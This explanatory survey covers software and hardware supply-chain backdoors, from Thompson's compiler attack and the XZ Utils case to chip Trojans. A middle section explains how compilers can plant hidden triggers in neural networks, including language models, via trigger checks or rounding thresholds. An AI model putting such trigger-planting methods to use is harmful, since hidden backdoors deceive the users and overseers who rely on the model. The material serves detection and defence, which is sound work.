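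Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that such backdoors are harder to detect in lower-level code, and that one in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to find.

### Thompson's code

Thompson mentioned at a conference in 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox, one of the developers of the Go programming language, then asked for it and published it with a commentary in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code dates from June 1975 at the latest and consists of 99 lines plus a 20-line script. It is simpler than Cox had expected. It checks each line as the compiler reads it, and adds a little text after a few distinctive lines. It does nothing when a programmer asks to see the text at an intermediate stage, where the additions would be visible.

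When Cox ran the code on a simulated Unix system, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918, about 20% more. Anyone who had kept a clean copy could have noticed the difference. But once the backdoored compiler was in place, compiling the clean source produced 12,918 bytes every time, so recompiling showed no change in size.

The original version was easier to detect because a bug made the compiler slightly longer each time it compiled itself. A more careful attacker would have avoided this. Thompson had got another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler, and they noticed the growth and experimented until the backdoor stopped reproducing. According to Thompson, they never found out what it was.

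Cox also wrote a modern version of the backdoor for the Go compiler, and restoring the clean source didn't remove it. Go has a partial defence because its compiler never has to compile itself. Anyone can start from an early version written in C and build each later version with an earlier one. A backdoor in a recent Go executable can't survive this, but the user still has to trust the C compiler that builds the first version.

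### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's solution, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first. The idea came from Henry Spencer, who described it in a few sentences and did not pursue it.

Let A be the suspect compiler's executable, s its source code and T an independent compiler for the same language. Write C(X, s) for the executable that compiler X produces from s. The tester makes two new executables:

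B = C(T, s)

D = C(B, s)

B will look different from A because T translates programs differently. But if T is honest, B does what the source code specifies. If A is also honest, it does the same, so A and B must produce identical output from the same input. Since A was made by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, D should match A bit for bit.

For example, suppose that s has 100 lines and describes a compiler that turns each line into one instruction. T is less efficient and turns each line into two instructions. A backdoor adds 20 instructions.

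| Executable | If A is clean | If A has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A, the suspect | 100 instructions | 120 instructions |
| B, made by T from s | 200 | 200 |
| D, made by B from s | 100 | 100 |
| Does D match A? | Yes | No |

B is twice as long as a clean A, but it still follows the source's rule of one instruction per line, so D has 100 instructions. The backdoor in A cannot get into B or D because A did not compile either of them.

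A match proves that the source code corresponds to the executable only under certain conditions:

- T must not contain a backdoor that affects this test. If T had the same backdoor as A, then B and D would inherit it and D would match A. T can have other faults, and it can be slow.
- The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Some compilers add the time or a file name to the executable, which would cause a mismatch without any attack.
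- The tester must have the exact source code and settings that produced A, and T must be able to compile that source.
- The computer and the program that compares the files must be honest too.

The defender chooses T, possibly long after the attack, and can repeat the test with several compilers, so an attacker would have had to corrupt all of them in advance. In a 2023 mailing-list exchange, *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, a critic objected that the method achieves nothing unless the tester can show that T is trustworthy or that the two compilers share no backdoor. The objection is logically correct, but a defender can make a shared backdoor very unlikely, for instance by writing a small compiler just for the test.

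Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of a Lisp compiler, and GCC, which is large and widely used. The dissertation also includes a formal proof and extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a later use of the technique on GNU Mes, a small compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. Developers compiled Mes on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and got identical executables each time. Wheeler notes that the three GCC versions have much in common, which weakens this evidence. The developers later got the same result with an unrelated compiler.

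A match shows that whatever the compiler does is in its source code, which makes the source worth reading, but the source could still contain harmful code.

### Infected tools in practice

The best-known real attack was much simpler than Thompson's. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers of iPhone apps to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. The copy added malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, to the apps they built, which then got into Apple's store. According to reports that Wheeler collects, the infected apps included WeChat and Angry Birds 2. News reports put the total in the hundreds, while the security company FireEye estimated more than 4,000. Several security firms found the code in apps already on sale, and Apple then began removing the apps.

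Comparing the counterfeit Xcode with Apple's unaltered copy would have revealed XcodeGhost, but reviewing an app's source code would not have. Thompson's attack is harder to detect because the official copy is itself corrupted.

In 2019, the security company Kaspersky disclosed an operation called ShadowHammer, in which attackers had altered the development software of at least three video-game companies. They changed one line so that the software used a malicious file in place of a Microsoft library (a collection of ready-made code) when it built a game. In 2020, a researcher described Octopus Scanner, malware that infected projects in the NetBeans programming tool and used the build process to spread.

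None of these attacks had to reproduce itself through a compiler's own executable. The closest to a real case on Wheeler's page is an anecdote from a programmer who spent 15 days trying to remove unwanted messages from a program. A former graduate student had supposedly corrupted the compiler so that it put the messages back, preserved the corruption when it compiled itself, and added a secret password to the login program. There seems to be no independent evidence for the story. Attackers may rarely use self-reproduction because simpler methods work, but a successful attack of this kind would also be among the least likely to be discovered.

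### Compilers for neural networks

Developers often use a compiler to turn a trained neural network into fast code for a particular phone or processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The training data, the weights and the network's structure are clean, so methods that inspect them can't find the backdoor.

The researchers modified TVM, a widely used compiler of this kind, so that it adds a small trigger check to every model it compiles. If the trigger is present, the check replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The backdoor worked in 100% of triggered tests. It did not reduce accuracy at all, because it left the model's own calculations unchanged.

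The trigger for images is a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try. The trigger for text, a pattern in the spacing of a repeated word, is weaker. A defender who knew the number of repetitions and the largest gap could try all the possibilities, about 9⁷ or 4.8 million, in about 80 minutes at 1,000 a second. But the pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would be very unlikely to contain it.

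Clifford and colleagues also examined the compiled code of a backdoored language model. The check had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They concluded that someone who knew exactly what to look for could find the check, but that detection was impractical in general. Running each input a second time with a little noise could expose the backdoor, but this would double the computation, and an attacker could again plan for the noise.

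The attack requires control of the compiler. An attacker could distribute ready-compiled models, offer a corrupted compiler for download or contribute malicious code to a legitimate compiler project. A user who receives a ready-compiled model and can get the original weights can compile them again with a trustworthy compiler. Malicious code contributed to a project is in the compiler's source, where a careful reader could find it but diverse double-compiling would not. Automated checks for programming errors would probably miss it too, because the code contains no error.

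Corrupted software can also interfere earlier, during training. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a malicious extension to the training engine of ONNX Runtime, another widely used tool. The extension can change the weights in memory without altering the developer's training script or the saved model file.

### When the compiler is honest

An attacker may not need to tamper with the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a model that behaves normally until the user compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler.

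The attack exploits rounding. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which can change the results because computers keep only a limited number of digits. If a computer kept three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because it would round each sum down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. Chen and colleagues found that compiling normal models changed their outputs by less than a millionth and didn't change the label of any sampled input.

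The attacker makes this tiny difference matter. Suppose a neuron outputs

max(0, z − V)

where z depends on the input and V is a threshold that the attacker sets. For a triggered input, z might be 0.5000002 before compilation and 0.5000004 afterwards. With V = 0.5000003, the neuron outputs exactly 0 in the original model and 0.0000001 in the compiled one. The attacker chooses a trigger that raises z, so for ordinary inputs z stays below V in both versions. Further training then teaches the later layers to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the neuron's output is above 0.

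The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100%. The original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary inputs, so comparing them on a normal test set would not have revealed the backdoor. Two language models that classify text gave similar results.

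The main version of the attack assumes the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use. Backdoors prepared for one compiler sometimes worked with others, but not reliably. Fine-tuning the model before compilation was a better defense than the researchers' cautious verdict suggests. It cut the attack's success rate on three models from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

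Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody was known to have tampered with. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original at least 80% of the time. They call these natural triggers, but the comparison with a backdoor is weak. They found the patterns by searching for inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost tied, so that a very small change can reverse their order. The patterns were also fairly large, and nobody had chosen the model's answer in advance.

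In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to seven open language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The payload appears only if the input contains a trigger and the user has switched on a method that makes the model run faster, such as compiling it or storing its weights with fewer digits. The average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on the method. The tests used questions with two possible answers, such as whether a treatment is safe, so they don't show that the attack can make a model write a long, specific text.

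The strongest of the three defences that Wang and colleagues tried cut the attack's success rate to at most 2%. A user can also optimise the model first and then test the version that will run. The attacker can then no longer rely on the original model passing its tests, but the tester still has to find the trigger.

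## The XZ Utils backdoor in open-source software

In early 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, put a backdoor into two of its official releases. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on some remote Linux systems without logging in. The malicious code came from the project itself, so the attack did not require a corrupt compiler. Hardly any of that code was in a form that a reviewer would read. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, use XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

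### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format in the 2000s and still ran the project as an unpaid hobby when the attack began. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from public emails and code changes.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code). More patches followed that still look fine in retrospect. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four patches, and a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, but both kept pressing him to hand over the project. Many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches, so Cox thinks they were probably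 fakes. *Closing the Chain* (2025), a comparison of three major software supply-chain incidents, also treats the two as suspected false identities.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time and, two days later, redirected the reports from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to find bugs. In July, for the OSS-Fuzz tests only, Jia Tan switched off a feature that the backdoor would later depend on. Both changes could have had innocent reasons.

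Version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, came out on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the attacker's first patch. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits (recorded code changes) with malicious content. The rest of the attacker's activity looked like normal development, and much of it was useful.

### Where the code was

The XZ source code was in a public repository, but Linux distributors usually built the program from a release archive, which the maintainer prepares for each version. An archive normally contains some build scripts that the repository lacks, so a difference between the two is not suspicious in itself.

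The attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as two compressed files in a folder of test data. Testing a compression program requires damaged and unusual files, and a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of them by hand. A reviewer can't read such files as code. The script that unpacked the hidden code and added it to the program was only in the release archive, as Red Hat (2024) confirmed in its warning to users.

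A reviewer who read the repository would therefore have seen two opaque test files and nothing that unpacked them. The one small clue was that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the new files, as Andres Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

The script added the backdoor only on Linux computers with a common type of processor, and only when building a Debian or Red Hat style package. So a developer who compiled the archive by hand to examine it would have got a program without the backdoor. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to hinder investigators.

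### From a compression library to remote logins

The attacker's real target was OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a Linux server over a network. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify it to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and manages background services. The library that sends these reports loads XZ's compression library, so code from both runs inside the login service and can access its memory.

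The backdoor had to run early in a program's startup. A running program keeps a table of addresses for the functions it uses from libraries, and for security, many programs fill in this table at startup and then lock it. In June 2023, a "Hans Jansen", who seems to exist nowhere else online, had contributed a feature to XZ that picks the fastest version of a certain function for the user's processor. It makes this choice before the table is locked. The backdoor ran at that point and, as Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script*, replaced the address of a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys, so that certain login attempts passed through the attacker's code first.

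That code looked for a hidden command with a valid digital signature. If it found one, the server ran the command; otherwise, the login continued as normal. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reported that the attacker had hidden the public key, which the code used to check signatures, in the library's machine code. Only the holder of the matching private key could sign a command, so the backdoor was a working example of the signature-locked triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues had analysed in theory.

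The signature also covered the server's identity key, according to a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that Patrakov (2024) forwarded to the mailing list where Freund had announced the backdoor. Someone who recorded a command sent to one server therefore could not reuse it on another. Defenders also could not find infected servers by sending the trigger and watching the response.

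### Half a second

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A rejected login took 0.807 seconds, up from 0.299. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He said in his message that he is not a security researcher, but he kept looking for the cause over several weeks.

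He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, then found the malicious script in the official archive. To see what the code did, he recorded the processor's activity with the backdoor active and inactive and looked for where the two recordings diverged. The delay came from the backdoor's search through the names of functions in memory. The backdoor was hard to study because it did nothing when he started the login service by hand in the usual way, or when it detected certain debugging tools.

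Freund published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. Users of Red Hat's distributions had reported the Valgrind errors on 4 March, but the attacker, Jia Tan, was the maintainer who dealt with the problem. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, and the next day replaced the two test files with versions meant to stop the errors.

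The attacker may have been in a hurry, which could explain the errors, though there is no direct evidence of haste. At the end of February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading XZ, which would have cut the backdoor's route to OpenSSH. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this sped up the attack.

Few ordinary users were affected, because the two versions had reached mostly pre-release Linux systems. The backdoor worked in Debian's development version. Fedora's test version contained the bad library, but Red Hat believed the malicious code had not taken effect there. On 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian, Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1.

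### Would better review have caught it?

Freund started investigating because of a slow login. He had no special access, and he could trace the problem because the source, the archive and the project's history were all public. In that respect, the case can be read as a success for open source. But if the attacker had written a faster search and tested the code properly, Freund would have had no reason to look. Nobody reviewing XZ itself had found anything in those five weeks.

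*Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes that several people approve each component and that automated systems run it in isolation to observe its behaviour. More reviewers would probably have helped, but XZ barely had one maintainer with time to spare, and an attacker who could invent the personas Kumar, Ens and Jansen might also have invented a fake reviewer. Running the library in isolation would have shown nothing unusual unless the test happened to reproduce the right kind of package inside the right login service.

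Building from the repository instead of the archive is a simpler precaution. Arch Linux switched to this for XZ on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and the Haiku operating system followed two days later. Building from the repository would have stopped this backdoor, because the repository didn't contain the script that unpacked it. Another attacker could put the script in the repository too, but then every developer who followed the project could see it.

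### SolarWinds and the altered build

Building from reviewed source gives no protection if the attacker controls the build machine. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the company installed a program on its build system. When SolarWinds compiled its Orion product, this program replaced a source file with an altered one and put the original back afterwards.

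SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature was valid, but it showed only that the update came from SolarWinds, not that it matched the source code its programmers had written. As with Thompson's compiler, reading that source code would not have revealed the backdoor. An independent build from the same source would have produced a different program, and reproducible builds, described in a later section, make it possible to detect tampering through such a comparison.

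Many customers installed the update, but the attackers exploited far fewer of them. This made discovery less likely, because most customers had a backdoor on their network but no intrusion to notice. The security company FireEye eventually discovered the attack while investigating a break-in to its own systems. As with XZ, investigators noticed an effect first and traced it back to the code.

### Stolen accounts in 2025 and 2026

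Most attackers take over the account of someone who is already trusted, rather than spend two years earning a maintainer's trust. Many recent cases involve npm, a registry where JavaScript developers share packages of code.

In late 2025, a campaign called Shai-Hulud 2.0 put code that steals passwords and access keys into npm packages. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign compromised thousands of organisations, including banks and governments. It also mentions Notepad++, a text editor whose developers reported that state-sponsored attackers had replaced its official program files with infected ones.

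On 11 July 2026, attackers published a malicious version of jscrambler, a legitimate npm package. As soon as a developer installed it, the package ran a program that stole cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI coding tools (SC Media, *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer*, 2026). npm had recently introduced security measures against such attacks, but they did not stop this one.

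ChainDrop, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), followed in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* give different counts, and TechRadar's comes from the security company Aikido. The attackers had broken into GitHub accounts connected with several popular libraries. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) seems to describe the same outbreak and traces it to a single compromised account.

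Two billion installs a month is about 2.8 million an hour, so even a quick response may come too late for a package that popular, although not every install would have fetched an infected version. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports supporting research by the data company Databricks. Of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026, only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads.

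Most of these attacks were less subtle than XZ. The jscrambler code, for example, needed no trigger and acted on everyone who installed it. This gave defenders far more to notice, and reports appeared within two days. Attacks on small targets can still go unnoticed for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. Malicious packages may also become harder to recognise. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blames a North Korean group for the recent surge in attacks and says generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like.

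### Automated searches for backdoors

Software projects could check for backdoors automatically each time the code changes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) introduces Lily, a tool that does this without an AI model. Lily uses fuzzing, the method OSS-Fuzz uses, in which a program generates many inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code.

Lily runs the new version of a program for ten minutes and records the kinds of request each input makes it send to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce for the same input. Checking only for unusual behaviour gave false alarms in 14% of tests on harmless commits, and checking only for new behaviour did so in 10%. Requiring both cut the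 rate to 0.2%.

The tests covered 13 programs, with three backdoors from real attacks and ten that researchers had written. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. Pairs of releases of the PHP programming language differed by more than two million lines on average, and Lily's reports narrowed these to about 11 for reviewers to check.

Kokkonis and colleagues did not test Lily on XZ, and it would probably have failed because a fuzzer can't produce a valid signature by chance and the backdoor was active only inside OpenSSH. The researchers reply that code a fuzzer can't reach shows up as unreached in its coverage reports and may attract attention, but that depends on how well a project's tests work. In their sample of 337 commits, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, so one more unreached section would hardly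 have stood out. With modern test setups, however, coverage was nearly complete for most commits.

Lily compares two versions and needs the source code, but many customers have only the compiled program. In a project by the software company Quesma, Grabowski and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in machine code. They planted backdoors in several open-source network programs, compiled the programs and gave the agents standard tools for analysing machine code. To succeed, an agent usually had to identify the function that contained the backdoor.

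In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the backdoors in 49% of attempts, although the team had not tried hard to hide them. Across all models, agents reported a problem in 28% of attempts on clean programs. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists later results, two of which appear here beside Lily's.

| Tool | What it examines | Backdoors found | False alarms |
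|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | One commit, with source code | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | A whole release, with source code | 83% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A compiled program | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | A compiled program | 46% | 0% |

The 0% false-alarm rate is promising, but the whole test had only 33 tasks, and only some of them included clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001%, because almost all software is clean. Scores also varied a lot with the settings. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors without the highest effort setting.

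Some failures were errors of judgement. In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function that ran an attacker's commands, but decided it was probably a normal feature and moved on without checking where the commands came from. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and described in detail a backdoor that did not exist.

These scores are probably out of date. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra, which is not on Quesma's list, solved 88.0% of the challenges at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI in November to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack and for a backdoor used by the hacking group Turla.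 Neither result measures how often a model notices a backdoor that nobody has told it about, or how often it raises a false alarm.

The XZ backdoor's code was in the compiled library on every affected computer, so a tool that reads machine code could in principle have found it. But the attacker had disguised the code, and Grabowski and colleagues expect future attackers to adjust theirs until publicly available models no longer detect it. They suggest defenders use private models that attackers can't test against.

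## Altered circuits in computer chips

Even if nobody has tampered with a program's source code or compiler, the program still depends on the chip that runs it. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuitry, can defeat the protections of every program on the machine, and no software update can remove it. Researchers have designed several and manufactured at least one. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that nobody had yet found one outside research. The best-known public allegations since then have come without physical evidence.

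### From design to factory

Engineers describe what a chip should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. They often buy ready-made blocks of the design from other companies. Software turns the description into a network of gates, small circuits that each carry out one logical operation, then places the gates and routes the wires between them. Most gates come from a library of standard cells, ready-drawn circuits for a particular manufacturing process. The result is a layout file with the shape and position of every part. A factory makes the chips from this file, and other companies may package, test and ship them.

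Chip designers usually don't own the factory that makes their chips. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020, which few designers could afford.

The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* lists seven sources of Trojans: the design team, the sellers of purchased circuit blocks, the design software, the factory, testing, distribution, and chips whose circuits users can reprogram. Malicious design software would work much like Thompson's compiler. A careful engineer might find a Trojan added during design in the design files, but one added at the factory exists only in the finished chip.

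### A2 and the capacitor that counts

Yang's team, at the University of Michigan, put a Trojan in the OR1200, an open-source processor, and had the chip manufactured with a 65-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations). Like most processors, the OR1200 has a privilege bit, which is 0 while an ordinary program runs and 1 while the operating system is in control. The Trojan lets an ordinary program set this bit to 1.

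To stay hidden, the Trojan has to wait for an event that hardly ever happens by accident, such as a rare signal switching many times in quick succession. A digital counter that did this needed 91 cells. The researchers used a capacitor instead, a component that stores electric charge. Each time the chosen wire switches, a small capacitor passes some charge to a larger one. If their capacities are C₁ and C₂, the supply voltage is V and the larger capacitor is at V₀, its voltage rises by

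C₁(V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose V is 1 volt and C₁ is a tenth of the total capacity. Each switch then closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the capacitor's voltage and 1 volt, so after N switches the voltage is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which passes half a volt at the seventh switch. Charge also leaks away constantly, so occasional switching never fills the capacitor. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit sets the privilege bit to 1.

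The chosen wire switches when a program makes a particular arithmetic error, which normal software has no reason to repeat. An attacker's program repeats the error to set off the trigger. In the manufactured chips, the simpler version of the trigger activated after an average of about 7 switches at a rate of 120 million switches per second, and about 12 at 11 million per second. The attack worked in all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary programs never set it off.

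The trigger is about the size of one or two standard cells. Yang and colleagues put it at less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The dimensions in their photograph, 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres, give a much smaller figure, about 0.0006%.

Digital simulation misses A2 for two reasons. Designers simulate a chip before they send it to the factory, when the Trojan doesn't exist yet. Digital simulators also treat every wire as either 0 or 1, so they can't represent a partly charged capacitor. Analogue simulators can, but they are too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of cycles, so the researchers had to manufacture the chip to find out whether their attack worked.

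Functional tests, which run programs on the finished chip and check the results, would detect the altered circuit only if a program happened to cause the rapid switching and the changed bit then affected the results. Most programs give the same results with or without extra privileges.

The researchers had the processor's design with every signal named, but an attacker in a factory would have to work out which wire and which bit to use from the chip's geometry alone. Yang and colleagues showed that this is feasible for the privilege bit by running test programs in a simulation without signal names and looking for a bit that changed at the right moments.

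The attacker also needs free space near the wire. Standard cells typically cover only 60% to 70% of a layout, because the wiring needs room, and software fills the gaps with cells that do nothing. Designers can try to leave fewer gaps. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024), four teams with 23 designers in total hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three attackers tried to insert Trojans, but even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

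### A weaker random-number generator

Becker and his co-authors designed a Trojan that adds nothing to the chip and changes only its doping, the impurities that give each region of silicon either spare electrons or a shortage of them. A transistor works because regions of the two types lie next to each other. Swapping the type in a few places can permanently fix a gate's output at 1 or 0 without changing the shape of any wire or transistor.

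They applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, drawn with a public library of cells. Computers use such generators to make secret keys. This one produces each 128-bit output r by encrypting a number c with a key K, using the standard cipher AES:

r = AES_K(c)

Normally K and c are each 128 random bits. The Trojan fixes all of K and 96 bits of c at values the attacker knows, so only 32 random bits remain. The attacker can list every possible output by running the same encryption for each possible value of those 32 bits.

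| | Possible outputs | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Honest generator | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |
| With the Trojan | 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |

The attacker changes only four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 storage cells. This reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

The weakened generator still passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers because AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the outputs look unrelated even when the inputs differ in only a few bits.

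The chip also tests itself each time it powers up by feeding the generator a fixed input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. A random choice of constants would pass this check about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the attacker can search for constants that pass in a simulation beforehand. According to the extended version of the paper (2014), Intel deliberately left out the usual test connections because an attacker could use them to read the generator's secrets. This made the self-test the only functional test the Trojan had to pass.

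A test that looks for repeated outputs would do better. The altered generator has only 4.3 billion possible outputs, so it has an even chance of repeating one within about 77,000 outputs, or a little over a megabyte of data. An unaltered generator would practically never repeat a 128-bit number. But the attacker can make repeats rarer by leaving more bits random. With 64 random bits, a tester would need about 5 billion outputs for an even chance of a repeat. The attacker would then need up to 2⁶⁴ guesses, which takes a lot of computing but is far easier than 2¹²⁸.

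Becker and colleagues believed that a microscope would not reveal the change either. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed on a specially made chip that an electron microscope can distinguish the two types of doping. But inspectors would have to strip the chip down to its lowest layers, and Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

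### Comparison with a trusted chip

Many proposed detectors compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean, often called a golden chip. They measure side channels, which are physical effects such as power use, heat, timing and radio emissions. A Trojan may alter these even if the chip's outputs stay the same.

According to Becker and colleagues, the method typically finds only Trojans that are at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the whole design. A2 is smaller. In simulation, its trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts. The processor used 17 to 24 milliwatts when running programs, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts.

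A reference chip is also hard to get. If the same factory made every copy, a defender has to confirm that one of them is clean, and thorough checks destroy the chip. The defender can measure a few chips before taking them apart, then keep the measurements if the chips appear clean. But inspection may miss a Trojan meant to escape it, like the one by Becker and colleagues, and the reference measurements may then come from an altered chip.

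Inspecting only a sample of chips can also miss the altered ones. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could alter only part of a batch if the attack were valuable enough to justify a second set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit. If 1% of the chips are altered, the chance that ten random chips are all clean is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A buyer would have to inspect 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

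### Photographing every cell

Inspectors do not need a reference chip if they have the layout file and can compare it with photographs of the real circuit. Few public experiments had tested this on whole chips before 2023, when *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested it on four chips from successive generations of technology.

One member of the team had designed the chips and had them made before the project began, so it was too late to put Trojans in them. Instead, he made ten changes to each design file, so that the real chip seemed to have four extra logic cells and six replaced ones. His colleagues, who didn't know where the changes were, ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer with an electron microscope. A program then compared each cell in the pictures with the design file.

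| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The program found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for an analyst to check the images by hand. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the newest chip. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), Puschner says the results give cause for "cautious optimism" and explains that one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on a chip with features that small.

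The program took two to five hours per chip, so the microscope accounts for most of the time. The inspection also destroys the chip. Imaging the 299 chips in the sampling example, at 36 hours each, would take one microscope about 15 months of continuous operation.

These results suggest that Yang and colleagues were too pessimistic when they argued that A2's extra gate would be almost impossible to pick out under a microscope because it looks like all the others. A2 sits where the layout file shows an empty gap or a filler cell, and Puschner's program found all 16 logic cells that appeared in place of filler. These results don't extend to the doping Trojan, which leaves the visible pattern of every cell intact.

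The team could not tell whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor pictures or from cells that really look alike. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026). They compared the positions of vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged many examples of each type of cell to remove noise.

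This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first program had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip. Bright flaws in the pictures of the 65-nanometre chip looked like vias. Computation took up to a day per chip, and manual checking took another two to four hours.

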